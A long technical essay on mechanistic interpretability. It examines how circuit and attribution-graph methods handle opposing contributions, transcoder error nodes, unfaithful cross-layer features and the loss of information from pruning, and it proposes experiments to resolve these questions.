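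Running the circuit alone may not reveal the missing OR edges, because one edge from each gate is enough to reproduce the behaviour. An earlier version of *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) reports that its fuller circuits did not match the model's output significantly better than existing ones. A circuit can therefore reproduce an answer while including only one of several inhibitors, each of which can suppress an alternative on its own.

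## Whether opposing contributions are part of the mechanism

Missing inhibition may not always be a fault in the graph, although the examples so far treat it as one. Much of what pushes against a token may have little to do with that token. Components write to the residual stream for many purposes, and almost any vector they write will point slightly towards or away from a given token. If most opposing contributions are incidental in this way, including them makes a graph larger but no more informative.

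*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026), a single-author preprint from September, makes the fullest case for this view. Copy suppression and the known-entity features are clear counterexamples, because in both cases the opposition is the mechanism. The dispute is about how much of the opposition in an ordinary prediction resembles those cases.

### Three ways to count 90% of a prediction

Oskin trained a model with the architecture of GPT-2 Small and divided it into 46,080 components, each a single MLP neuron or one of the 64 channels of an attention head. If κ stands for a component's direct contribution to the predicted token's logit, the number of components needed to reach 90% of the total (leaving aside the embeddings) depends on the choice of total:

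- The net denominator is Σκ, the sum with signs.
- The positive-only denominator is Σmax(κ, 0), which leaves out negative contributions.
- The absolute denominator is Σ|κ|, which adds up the sizes of all contributions.

Suppose two components contribute +1.0 each, two hundred contribute +0.1 each and another two hundred contribute −0.1 each. The table gives the counts for this example and the medians for 115 predictions by Oskin's model, each with a probability of at least 0.3:

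| Denominator | Total in the example | Components for 90%, example | Components for 90%, real model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net | 2 | 2 | 53 |
| Positive only | 22 | 180 | 11,974 |
| Absolute | 42 | 360 | 23,971 |

The gap is this large because the total size of the negative contributions was 20 times the net. Across eighteen models, twelve of them trained by other groups, the median ratio was seven. In those twelve, the net count ranged from 31 to 330 components and the absolute count from about 3,300 to 210,000.

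Oskin concludes that a few dozen components carry a prediction, and that the absolute count is wrong because it includes opposing contributions as part of the answer. On this account, most of the rest is "carriage", which moves information between layers and keeps the residual stream organised. This produces many positive and negative contributions to any token, which nearly cancel at the output.

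Oskin extends the criticism to the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, which also rank by absolute values. But those graphs contain only the few features active on a prompt, and the acronym graph had 55 nodes at the default threshold, so the inflation is probably much smaller, although no one seems to have measured it.

### Small sets that change or reproduce the answer

To test whether the counted contributions matter, Oskin removed components at the position of the prediction, starting with the largest positive contributor, and reran the model. Removing the top 128 changed nearly every prediction, while removing 128 at random rarely did. The smallest group of top contributors whose removal changed the predicted token had a median size of 13, excluding the 27% of predictions for which no such group existed.

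Ranking by signed contribution also made removals more specific to the token. When Oskin removed 16 components, the token's logit fell by 5.1 times the average change in other logits, compared with 2.9 times for a ranking by absolute value. This is weak evidence against the absolute ranking, because it includes components that oppose the token. Removing them raises the token's logit, so the ranking would score badly on this measure even if they were essential to the mechanism.

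Both sides of the dispute can accept that the largest positive contributors matter, so a more relevant test is whether a small set of components can produce the token without the opposing contributions. Oskin kept a few components, set every other neuron and attention channel at that position to zero, and let the kept ones recompute. To find the set, Oskin started with the components whose removal changes the token, restored the components that feed any member that had lost its input until the model produced the token, and then removed every member that wasn't needed.

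The search found a set for 115 of 150 sampled predictions, with a median size of 8 components. Oskin had already excluded the 12% for which the token embedding alone was enough. Eight random components never reproduced the token, and the eight largest contributors did so in only 7% of cases. In the twelve models from other groups, median sizes ranged from 2 to 16, but the search often failed in some of them. In Llama 3.2 1B, for example, it succeeded on 60 of 150 predictions.

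The controls show that not just any eight components would do. They don't show that the opposing contributions are irrelevant, because setting those contributions to zero makes the task easier. Suppose the eight components raise the right token's score by 2 and its nearest rival's by 1, while the deleted components lower the right token's score by 4 more than the rival's. The right token then scores higher only because the deleted components are missing.

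A related result suggests that the choice of replacement values matters. Oskin kept only the components that make up 90% of the net contribution and replaced the rest. The prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with average values and 3% with values from another input. Oskin concedes that zeros inflate that figure because they remove the opposing contributions. The preprint doesn't report running the search for 8-component sets with average values or values from other inputs.

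Oskin addresses this by replacing the zeros with predictions of each layer's output. A linear map, fixed across texts, makes each prediction from the vector that enters the layer. With these predictions, a simpler version of the search needed 18 components, compared with 16 for zeros. This is good evidence that small sets don't depend on setting everything else to zero. But the map predicts each layer's combined output, in which positive and negative contributions have already offset each other. The experiment therefore shows that a few components suffice when the usual cancellation takes place, but not whether the cancellation responds to those components.

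As with the edge circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the sets aren't unique. A search that began with random components succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 89% for the original search. The two resulting sets typically shared about 31% of their combined members, and in a fifth of cases they shared none. A set of eight is therefore one way to produce the token, and the full model may use several at once. The set is also sufficient only at a single position. The full model still runs at the other positions, so attention channels in the set can draw on everything it computed for earlier tokens.

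### The search for "not this token" circuits

Oskin also tested directly for suppression, using pairs of positions that share their last four tokens but lead to different confident predictions, such as X at the first and Y at the second. If suppression keeps the model from predicting X at the second position, opposition to X should be unusually strong there.

In tests of 100 pairs on each of six models, X's net contribution was still positive at the position where it lost in at least 95% of pairs. Y won because its components contributed more, by a median of three to five logits. Removing eight of the components that promoted the winner changed the prediction in 30–72% of pairs, depending on the model. Removing eight that opposed the loser made the loser win in only 8–26%.

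An appendix compares the opposition to X with the opposition to control tokens: another candidate from the model's fifty most likely tokens, and a random word. The table shows negative mass divided by positive mass, then the rise in a token's logit after the removal of its eight strongest opponents:

| Model | Ratio, X | Ratio, candidate | Ratio, random | Rise, X | Rise, candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
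| Oskin's main model | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.02 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.86 | 0.88 | 1.01 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.91 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

The opposition to X was also no more concentrated than expected by chance. When Oskin randomly reassigned the signs of X's contributions, the share of components needed to account for 90% of the negative mass changed by no more than about a percentage point.

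In the main model, about three quarters of the mass on both sides came from each component's average output, which is the same at every position and so doesn't depend on the text. This is probably the best evidence for the background view. The share was only half in GPT-2 and a quarter in Gemma and Qwen, but removing the constant part didn't change the comparison with the control tokens in any model.

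These comparisons could still miss suppression that decides an answer. Suppose X has 125 logits of positive mass and 120 of negative mass, a ratio of 0.96. A suppressor that subtracts 2 more logits would raise the ratio to 0.976. That increase is smaller than the 0.02 difference between X and the other candidate in Oskin's table, yet two logits can easily change which token ranks first. The other candidate is also an imperfect control, because a head that suppresses every likely token would affect both.

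Splitting attention heads into channels makes their effects harder to detect. If a head lowers a token's logit by 2 and spreads this evenly over its 64 channels, each channel contributes only about −0.03. Removing the eight strongest opposing channels would then recover at most 0.25 of the 2 logits. McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression in GPT-2 Small, so a test that finds nothing unusual in that model may lack the power to detect it. The test would entirely miss inhibition like that of the known-entity features, because it leaves no negative contribution at the output.

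### What the 53 components leave out

The net count also depends on which contributions one assumes cancel each other. If the opposing mass is 20 times the net, the positive mass is 21 times the net, so a set that carries 0.9 times the net holds 0.9/21, or about 4%, of the positive mass. At the eighteen-model median ratio of seven, the share is 0.9/8, or about 11%.

The other 96% of the positive mass and all of the negative mass nearly cancel, because together they add up to only 0.1 times the net. But a sum doesn't determine which terms offset which. In the example with two components of +1.0, one could pair the two hundred contributions of −0.1 with the two hundred of +0.1, so that the two large components supply the answer. One could also pair twenty of the negative contributions with the two large components and the other 180 with 180 of the small positive ones, so that the remaining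 twenty small positive contributions supply the answer.

Ranking components from the largest positive contribution down amounts to choosing the first pairing. The running total passes the net after a few dozen components. It would climb to 21 times the net if one continued through all the positive contributions, and the negative ones would then bring it back down. Oskin notes that reaching 99% of the net takes only 16–25% more components than reaching 90%. One would expect such a small increase near the start of the climb, and it gives little information about the thousands of components further down.

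There is still a good reason to single out the 53 components. They each contribute about 1.7% of the net on average, roughly eleven times the 0.15% average for the next 12,000 or so, which complete the positive-only count. This comparison is rough because it combines separate medians, but it suggests that the top components aren't an arbitrary selection.

The assumption of independent cancellation holds less well when components are removed. If the remainder cancelled in the same way regardless of the top components, removing them would lower the logit by the sum of their contributions. In Oskin's model, the logit fell by only 42% of that sum for the top 4 components, 50% for the top 16 and 47% for the top 64. Oskin attributes the shortfall to self-repair, in which the remaining components change their outputs. Some of the shortfall could also come from the final normalisation, which magnifies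 what is left when the vector shrinks. It is unclear from either explanation whether opposing components weakened or supporting ones strengthened, but at least part of the remainder seems to respond to the top components.

The net denominator is also unstable when the net is small. In one of the five well-trained copies of the main model, four attention channels wrote almost the same large vector at every position. The net count for that copy was one or two components, but rose to 94 after Oskin subtracted each component's average.

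Inside a graph, the instability grows with every step. For inputs of +6, −5 and +1, which sum to 2, the signed shares are 300%, −250% and 50%, and a path with three steps of 300% would multiply credit by 27. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) prevents this by keeping the denominator at or above 80% of the absolute total. In this example, the denominator becomes 9.6 instead of 2, so the +6 gets a share of 62.5%. Oskin acknowledges that a signed denominator is unsafe over repeated steps but defends it for a single sum at the output. Even one step back, a signed count was undefined for a third of the nodes in the main model's graph, because their inputs added up to zero or less.

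### Opposition that follows the signal

A more direct approach is to change a strong component and check whether the components opposing it change too. In the earlier example of +10 against −9, halving the +10 gave a total of −4 because the opposition stayed fixed, as background would. If the opposition is instead a response to the strong component, it halves too, and the total is +0.5. An explanation of the strong component's effect then has to include the opposition.

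Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, ran an experiment of this kind on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers moved these core neurons in steps from their normal activation towards their activation on the opposite statement, and measured how much later components contributed to the verdict at each step. The contribution E of a component was close to a straight line,

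E(λ) = c + γλ

where λ is 1 in the normal run, 0 when the core carries no information about the verdict and −1 when its signal is reversed. The constant c is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the core. A component with negative γ is a counterweight, whose push against the verdict weakens as the core's signal weakens.

Of 81 directions tested (neurons or similar units), 52 were counterweights, 16 reinforced the core and 13 had no reliable slope. Lines fitted to three values of λ predicted measurements at intermediate values with R² between 0.65 and 0.91. In GPT-2 Small's circuit for indirect object identification, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed such a line, and all seven were counterweights.

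These results show that some opposition is tied to the signal it opposes, even in a normal run, but not that most of it is. Ahmad and colleagues chose their 81 directions because the output weights promoted or suppressed words for truth and falsity, so counterweights could be much rarer among the tens of thousands of components in Oskin's count.

Carriage and counterweights may also overlap. Oskin reports that the fixed linear maps account for 74% of what a layer adds to the residual stream. This is a ratio of lengths. The ratio of squared lengths, the usual basis for explained variance, is about 55%. A component that always subtracts a fixed proportion of an earlier signal is itself linear, so such a map could absorb it. The success of a linear map is therefore not evidence that the computation it replaces is unrelated to the prediction.

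### Results that would favour each side

Oskin's preprint seems to have no published reply or independent replication so far. The closest related work, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), found that circuits made of neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of learned features. This supports the claim that small circuits exist among ordinary neurons, but it doesn't test what the opposing contributions do. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) found that in transformers that infer formulas from data, circuits chosen by direct contribution were consistently larger than those found by ablation. That fits Oskin's complaint about inflated counts, although the excess may have causes other than cancellation.

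The simplest experiment that could separate the two views is to repeat the search for small sufficient sets, using averages or values from other inputs instead of zeros. If sets of about eight components still reproduced most predictions, the background view would be much stronger. If the sets grew to hundreds or thousands, the original result would have depended heavily on removing the opposing contributions.

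The search for suppression needs to be tested on a known case, such as GPT-2 Small on prompts where copy suppression is active, once with separate channels and once with whole heads. If only the whole-head version detected the suppression, the negative result for channels would be weak evidence against suppression. If both versions detected it, the absence of similar cases among Oskin's pairs would suggest that strong suppression is uncommon.

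Researchers should also be able to trace why removing components lowers the logit by less than those components contribute. Suppose the top 16 components contribute 10 logits, but removing them lowers the logit by only 5. If researchers removed them again while holding all other outputs and the normalisation factor fixed, the drop would be 10. They could then repeat this test but allow the components that had opposed the token, and no others, to recompute their outputs. A drop close to 5 would mean that the opposing components had been responding to the top components, while a drop near 10 would mean that the recovery came from elsewhere.

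Researchers could find out how common such responses are by measuring γ for a random sample of opposing components, weighted by the size of their contributions. If the slopes were near zero for most of the opposing mass, that would support Oskin's description of it as background, even if some individual counterweights were strong. Consistently negative slopes would mean that a count of 53 components leaves out a large part of how the model sets the strength of its answer.

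## Error terms in replacement models

A graph can miss part of a mechanism even before pruning, because error nodes hold whatever the transcoders fail to reconstruct and have no inputs to trace. Pruning can then hide the signs of this loss.

### A match by construction

The local replacement model's output exactly matches the original model's on the prompt it was built for, however accurate its transcoders are. If an MLP's true output is y and the transcoders' reconstruction is ŷ, the error stored for that prompt is the constant y − ŷ, and adding it back always gives y. The outputs would match even if the transcoders always output zero, because the error would contain the MLP's entire output. The match is therefore not evidence that the two models compute the output in the same way.

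Adding the stored error makes the transcoder match the MLP on the original prompt, but not on other inputs. Suppose an MLP computes x², the transcoder has learned 2x, and x is 3 on this prompt. The MLP outputs 9 and the transcoder 6, so the stored error is 3 and the corrected total is 9. If an intervention raises x to 4, the MLP outputs 16, but the corrected transcoder gives 8 + 3 = 11. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it further away.

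### Causes hidden in error nodes

Suppose several features contribute +5 to a later feature, and an error node contributes −2. The true input is +3, but a graph that omits the error node shows +5. If the later feature needs an input above 2 to be active, and one of its sources supplies +2.5, the graph wrongly implies that removing that source would leave the feature active with an input of 2.5. Its input would actually fall to 0.5, and it would switch off.

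Because the completeness score ignores signs, the features' share of this input would be 71% whether the error were −2 or +2.

Displaying the error node corrects the sum, but the stored error stays fixed when researchers intervene. Suppose the −2 comes from a suppressor that the transcoder missed, which subtracts 0.4 for every unit the features supply. If researchers halve the features' contribution from 5 to 2.5, the suppressor in the original model subtracts only 1, and the total is 1.5. The graph still uses −2, so it predicts 0.5. The counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues measured behave like this suppressor, so a transcoder that missed one would cause the same kind of wrong prediction.

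An error node also combines everything the transcoders missed at one layer and token position. If two missed concepts contribute +3 and −3 to the same feature, the edge from the error node to that feature is zero, and the feature's inputs look fully explained. Ameisen and colleagues' published pseudocode ranks error nodes and features together by influence, so pruning can delete an error node whose contributions cancel.

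Where the errors are large, a reader can't trace the output back to the prompt. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, a prompt asks for an Office macro that searches for passwords, with scrambled letters and capitals to disguise the request. The model refuses, and features related to refusal are active at the start of its reply. But almost all the nodes on the disguised words are error nodes, so the graph doesn't show what triggered the refusal. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that the transcoder does badly here because the prompt differs so much from typical text. If so, graphs will tend to be least informative for unusual inputs, including many attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

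### Small gaps over several steps

The explained share of a path is the product of the explained shares of its steps, so even modest errors at each step leave much of a long path unexplained. If each step is 80% explained, a three-step path is about 51% explained and a seven-step path about 21%.

Errors also build up when the replacement model runs without the stored corrections. Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoders had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5% for the 18-layer research model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each layer's error changes the inputs to later layers, so their transcoders receive activations unlike those they were trained on. This helps explain why the replacement model predicted the same next token as the research model only 50% of the time, despite an average error of 11.5%.

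The 50% agreement was measured on prompts that the original model completes correctly with less than 80% confidence, and it would presumably be higher on easier tokens. The 50% figure is still a better guide to what the features can do on their own than the local replacement model's exact match.

An earlier experiment suggests that the location of an error matters as well as its size. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of a 70-million-parameter Pythia model. SAEs reconstruct activations from themselves instead of predicting an MLP's output from its input. The paper then built circuits, with both features and errors as nodes, for choosing between verb forms such as "has" and "have" after "The secretaries near the cars".

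The SAE errors accounted for only 1–15% of activation variance. But removing the residual-stream errors from the circuits severely disrupted the model and limited how well even large circuits could perform. Removing the attention and MLP errors did less harm. One likely reason is that the residual stream carries everything earlier layers have written, while an MLP error affects only what one layer adds.

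The error nodes alone weren't enough for the task either. When Marks and colleagues left every error node in place and ablated a few important features, the model's performance on the task disappeared. The model therefore needed both the features and the errors, and a graph showing only features would have omitted part of the mechanism.

### Patterns in the missing part

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that SAE errors have much more structure than random noise, whose effects on later features might largely average out. Using Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, they fitted linear maps that predict an SAE's error from the activation it reconstructs. On new tokens, the maps explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE. The size of the error was even more predictable, and larger SAEs mostly had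 high error on the same tokens as smaller ones.

This might let researchers predict which tokens will produce large error nodes before they build a graph. It also suggests that SAEs consistently fail to learn certain directions in the model's internal space. A larger SAE could learn some of these as new features.

Other errors may be harder to remove. Engels and colleagues found that, in the middle layers they studied most closely, the part of the error that a linear map couldn't predict stayed about the same as the SAEs grew, provided the number of active features was fixed. New SAEs trained on this part reconstructed it less well and found features that were less interpretable. This part also worsened the model's predictions in proportion to its size. These results concern SAEs, and transcoders may fail in additional ways because they have to reproduce a computation as well as represent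 its result.

Transcoder errors also vary across layers. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers. When they allowed the same number of active features at every layer, the unexplained share of variance rose from about 5–12% in the first few layers to over 40% in layers 15 to 19. Ameisen and colleagues found that middle layers tend to contain the more abstract features. A graph may therefore miss the most during the steps between recognising the words in a prompt and choosing an output.

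Zhuo and colleagues' own method lets the layers share one budget of active features, so that difficult layers can use more. In layers 15 to 19, this reduced the unexplained variance by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. Larger dictionaries also helped slowly, with each doubling of the number of features reducing the overall unexplained variance by about 11% of its value. At that rate, halving it would take about 76 times as many features, but the experiments covered only a fourfold range. If larger dictionaries don't reduce some of the error, as Engels and colleagues' results suggest for SAEs, halving it would take even more features.

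### The right output by a different mechanism

A transcoder can also reproduce an MLP's output perfectly while computing it differently. The error node is then zero, and nothing in the graph shows the difference.

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note for Anthropic, uses a model that returns the absolute value of each number in a list. For each number, the model has one neuron that responds to positive values and one that responds to negative values. A transcoder trained on random inputs learned features that matched these neurons almost exactly.

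Olah then made one particular input, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), recur in 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a feature that responded to this whole input and produced all three 1s together. The original model processes this input like any other, but the training penalty on active features is smaller for one feature than for three.

To see how the two mechanisms differ, suppose the new feature adds the first three numbers, subtracts 2, and writes the result to all three outputs if it is positive. For the repeated input, the result is 1, so all three outputs are correct. If the first number changes to 0.5, the original model returns (0.5, 1, 1), but this feature alone would produce (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A graph for the repeated input would have perfect completeness and replacement scores, but it would show each output depending on all three numbers, although in the original model each depends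 on only one.

Olah proposes fixing this by training the transcoder to match the model's Jacobian, a table of how much each output responds to a small change in each input. For the repeated input, the part of the model's table covering the first three numbers has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, while the memorised feature in the example puts 1s in all nine places. Penalising the difference removed that feature, although some of the remaining features were slightly distorted.

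Matching slopes may not be enough in larger models. Olah notes that a transcoder could manipulate its gradients without learning the right mechanism, and that a perfect match might be undesirable when neurons take part in several features. Olah calls the results very preliminary. They show that this failure can happen, but not how common it is in language models.

### Chains that cross-layer features collapse

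Separate transcoders for each layer have limited room to diverge from the model, because each must reproduce the model's true state after one layer. Olah compares this to requiring two sorting algorithms to have the same memory contents after every step. A cross-layer transcoder has more freedom, since one feature can write the results of several later steps.

Suppose one MLP uses "Copenhagen" to produce "Denmark", and a later MLP uses "Denmark" to produce "Danish". A cross-layer feature for "Copenhagen" could write "Denmark" to the first MLP's output and "Danish" to the second's. Both outputs would be correct, but the graph would have no edge from "Denmark" to "Danish". Suppressing "Denmark" in the original model would remove "Danish", while the graph would predict no change.

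The sparsity penalty can encourage such shortcuts. In Ameisen and colleagues' version, the penalty on a feature depends on the combined length of all its decoder vectors. At equal activation, four features that each write one vector of length 1 have a total length of 4, while one feature that writes four such vectors has a combined length of √4 = 2. The penalty also levels off for large values, which further reduces the penalty added by each extra output. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) reports that cross-layer transcoders failed in this way on a small Boolean model with a known circuit, representing a multi-step computation as a sum of one-step computations.

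The "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" prompt may be an example from a real model, since its cross-layer graph omits the chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features. That graph's average path length was 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for the separate transcoders. Nobody has established which graph is closer to the original model. With separate transcoders, one missing feature can break a long chain and prevent researchers from tracing it further back.

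Because the replacement score falls with every extra step, a cross-layer transcoder can get a higher score by skipping steps, whether or not the original model skips them. If 80% is explained at each step, about 44% is explained over a path of 3.7 steps and about 60% over a path of 2.3 steps.

Zhuo and colleagues' transcoder relied heavily on features in earlier layers. It averaged 13.8 active features per token at layer 3 but only 0.9 at the last layer, because features from earlier layers partly reconstructed the later layers' outputs. Some of this may be legitimate, since a concept can persist across many layers without new computation. Counts of active features can't distinguish that case from a collapsed chain of computation.

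### Perturbations as a test of mechanism

A more direct way to compare mechanisms is to make the same change in both models and compare the effects. Ameisen and colleagues did this at single token positions. They changed an earlier feature, or added a feature's encoder vector or a random direction to the residual stream, and compared the resulting changes at each later layer. They kept the stored errors constant in the local replacement model and froze attention patterns in both models.

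One layer after the intervention, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalised squared error was about 0.4. If two changes are equally large, a cosine similarity of 0.8 gives a normalised squared error of 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4. The averages are therefore consistent with a replacement model that at first gets the size of the change about right but its direction somewhat wrong.

Over further layers, the direction gradually became less accurate, while the error in size could become large. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that normalisation causes the size errors, because the original model rescales a vector as it grows but the local replacement model doesn't. Attention was frozen in both models, so the comparison also excludes any disagreement that changed attention patterns would cause.

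Larger transcoders had lower reconstruction error, but their responses were slightly less accurate in direction and had worse errors in size. This is a good reason not to use reconstruction error to measure whether a transcoder has learned the right mechanism.

The test also doesn't settle whether cross-layer or separate transcoders are more faithful. Their cosine similarities were broadly the same. Separate transcoders had a lower squared error one layer after the intervention, but in the largest versions their errors grew slightly faster over several layers.

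These results seem less favourable than those of the steering experiments, which usually confirmed the mechanisms Ameisen and colleagues had identified, but the steering experiments were an easier test. They typically changed several features together, checked whether the effects went in the expected direction, and used whichever intervention layer produced the largest effect. A graph can pass such a test even if it is wrong about the size of an effect or the steps that produce it.

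### Current scores

Zhuo and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the active features in a cross-layer transcoder, using the same 100 prompts for each. The table gives the average number of active features per token across all layers, the unexplained variance, and the two scores for the unpruned graphs:

| Method | Active features | Unexplained variance | Replacement score | Completeness score |
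|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned thresholds (JumpReLU) | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Equal number at each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Budget shared across layers and tokens | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Budget shared across layers (Cross-Layer TopK) | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

In the best case, about 10% of the input to an average node comes from error nodes, with more weight given to influential nodes. But 38% of the influence on the output originates in error nodes once one traces every path back to its source. From the definitions of the two scores, the average number of steps in such a trace is

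(1 − replacement score) / (1 − completeness score)

or 0.383/0.098, which is about 3.9. (This is approximate here because the published scores are averages over prompts.) A gap of 10% at each step therefore adds up to more than a third of the influence.

The transcoder with learned thresholds has the most unexplained variance but the second-highest replacement score, so better reconstruction doesn't always mean a higher replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this transcoder's score to its larger number of active features, which provide more paths for influence to travel through.

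A high score can also reflect direct paths from the prompt to the output. These can run through frozen attention heads without involving any transcoder feature, and they still count as explained. If the input tokens directly supply 40% of the output's absolute input, a transcoder with no active features would get a replacement score of 0.4.

Replacement and completeness scores can't be compared reliably across different models and prompts. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), which presents an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. These are well above Zhuo and colleagues' scores, although the transcoders explain a similar share of the variance, about 70–80% in *CLT-Forge* and 73% in Zhuo and colleagues' work. But the Llama model has 16 layers, fewer than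 half as many as the Qwen3-8B-Base model that Zhuo and colleagues used, and they excluded prompts with an easy next token. Either difference could affect the scores, so the higher numbers don't show that the library trains better transcoders.

Draye and colleagues tried to optimise the replacement score directly, but the results were unstable and noisy. Their transcoders minimise reconstruction error instead, as a proxy for the score. Neither objective directly rewards a transcoder for responding to changes as the original model does.

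## Adding up what was pruned

Replacement and completeness scores discard signs, so they can't show whether the edges that pruning deleted cancelled each other. Researchers who still have the unpruned table of edges can check by adding up the deleted edges with their signs, without running the model again. A feature's input in an attribution graph is the sum of its incoming edges, so the difference between its true input and its input in the pruned graph equals the sum of the deleted edges.

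### Positive, negative and net sums

For each node in the kept graph, three numbers describe the incoming edges it has lost:

- The positive sum adds up the deleted edges with positive values.
- The negative sum adds up the deleted edges with negative values.
- The net is the total of the two sums, which is the error in the node's displayed input.

Suppose a feature's surviving edges supply an input of 2.0, and pruning has deleted forty edges of +0.1 and thirty-nine of −0.1. The deleted edges sum to +4.0 and −3.9, a net of +0.1, so the true input is 2.1 and the graph seems to account for 95% of it. But the absolute values of the deleted edges total 7.9, almost four times the input that the surviving edges supply. On a similar prompt, the input would rise to 2.88 if the negative edges were 20% weaker, or to 6.0 if their sources were inactive, and nothing in the pruned graph would explain either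 change.

The table compares this feature with some other cases, two of them from earlier examples:

| Deleted edges | Positive sum | Negative sum | Net | Gross | Likely loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forty of +0.1, thirty-nine of −0.1 | +4.0 | −3.9 | +0.1 | 7.9 | Cancellation |
| Two hundred of +0.02 | +4.0 | 0 | +4.0 | 4.0 | Distributed contribution |
| Ninety of −0.1 | 0 | −9.0 | −9.0 | 9.0 | Distributed inhibition |
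| Five of +0.02 | +0.1 | 0 | +0.1 | 0.1 | Very little |

A large net made of small edges suggests a distributed contribution. Recording the largest deleted edge also helps, because a rule based on influence can delete a large edge into an unimportant node, and that single edge would then explain the net. A small net with a large gross total indicates cancellation. The first and last rows have the same net, so the net alone can't distinguish a serious loss from a trivial one.

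Chance can produce some of these patterns. If the deleted edges had independent random signs, the size of their net would typically be about the square root of the sum of their squares. For the seventy-nine edges of 0.1, that is 0.89, so a net of 0.1 is consistent with unrelated edges. The sums are therefore not enough to determine whether the cancellation is part of the mechanism or incidental. Researchers could calculate the sums separately for each source layer or token. A layer that supplied nearly all of the −3.9 would be worth investigating.

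Researchers should calculate the sums before they merge edges across positions, because merging can cancel large contributions and lower the gross total.

Adding up incoming edges can miss the loss of a feature that spreads its effect over many targets. *SCAN* (2026), a method for editing what a language model knows, prunes edges and then removes any node that no longer contributes to another node. Suppose a removed node had fifty outgoing edges of +0.04, each to a different feature. Each target loses only 0.04, but if each passes half of its input on to the output, the removed node's total effect on the output was 50 × 0.04 × 0.5 = 1.0. To detect this loss, researchers would also have to add up each removed node's outgoing edges, weighted by each target's signed effect on the output.

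### The conservation check in *DifFRACT*

*DifFRACT* applies a check of this kind to graphs for features in FLUX.1 schnell, an image-generating model. If h is the target feature's input and b is the part that doesn't depend on any source in the graph, such as the biases, then

h − b = ΣA

where the sum runs over the edges from all features, error nodes and model inputs. The paper calls this the conservation invariant. It holds exactly before any edges are dropped, so a violation measures what the graph has lost. The relative error is the size of the gap between the two sides divided by the size of h − b.

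Before pruning begins, the method drops edges smaller than 0.001. It then traces the inputs of at most 1,000 features, because each one takes a backward pass and a graph already takes about 40 minutes on a high-end GPU. Many features therefore contribute to the graph without having their own inputs traced. The method moves their contributions into truncation-error nodes, which it keeps separate from the nodes for transcoder error. This separation is useful because the remedy is a larger budget when truncation errors dominate and better transcoders when transcoder errors dominate. Pruning never removes either kind of node, because without them it would be hard to tell why the sum no longer balances.

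The table gives averages for 86 graphs, of which 51 are for features in the part of the model that processes the image and 35 are for features in the part that processes the text. The "before" figures for nodes and edges were taken after merging across positions.

| | Image features, before | Image features, after | Text features, before | Text features, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 888 | 337 | 1,007 | 473 |
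| Edges | 274,041 | 20,713 | 414,681 | 55,381 |
| Relative error | 7.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% | 9.1% |

Overall, pruning cuts the number of nodes by a factor of about 2.4 and the number of edges by a factor of about 10, and raises the mean relative error by about four percentage points. This is a small increase in error for such a large reduction in edges. The same tradeoff may not hold for language-model graphs, where Ameisen and colleagues typically cut the number of nodes tenfold.

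The error before pruning appears to include a real distributed contribution. For image features, the median gap was 3.10, against a median total of 50.5. Since almost all the dropped edges are smaller than 0.001, it takes roughly 3,100 or more of them to produce that gap. Rounding explains little of it, because more precise arithmetic changed the error by at most 0.35 percentage points in the four graphs retraced in the paper. The small edges also seem to contribute mostly in the same direction as the total, since the average signed loss at this stage was 7.5% of the total, close to the average absolute loss of 7.9%.

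For text features, the signed loss averaged 0.7%, but its absolute value averaged 5.1%, so some graphs must have lost positive contributions and others negative ones. A reader who saw only the signed average would conclude that the text graphs lose almost nothing at this stage.

The check has several weaknesses as a test for cancellation:

- It measures only the net. If pruning deleted edges of +4.0 and −3.9 into a target with a total of 50, the error would change by only 0.2 percentage points. The paper also refers to an "absolute attribution mass", but this is the size of the net gap, not a gross total.
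- Truncation-error nodes add contributions with their signs. Large opposing contributions from untraced features in the same layer and position can therefore leave a tiny edge, which the method drops if it is below 0.001.
- The published errors cover only the edges into the target. The hundreds of other nodes in each graph could have lost much larger shares of their inputs.

Deleting edges can reduce the error. Suppose the true total is 50 and the small edges already dropped contributed +3, so the graph adds up to 47 and the error is 6%. If pruning then deletes edges with a net contribution of −2, the graph adds up to 49 and the error falls to 2%, although the graph contains less of the computation. *DifFRACT* reports that this happened for some targets and describes it as an artefact of the measure. In another image model, SD3.5-medium, the median error fell from 42.6% to 41.1% after pruning.

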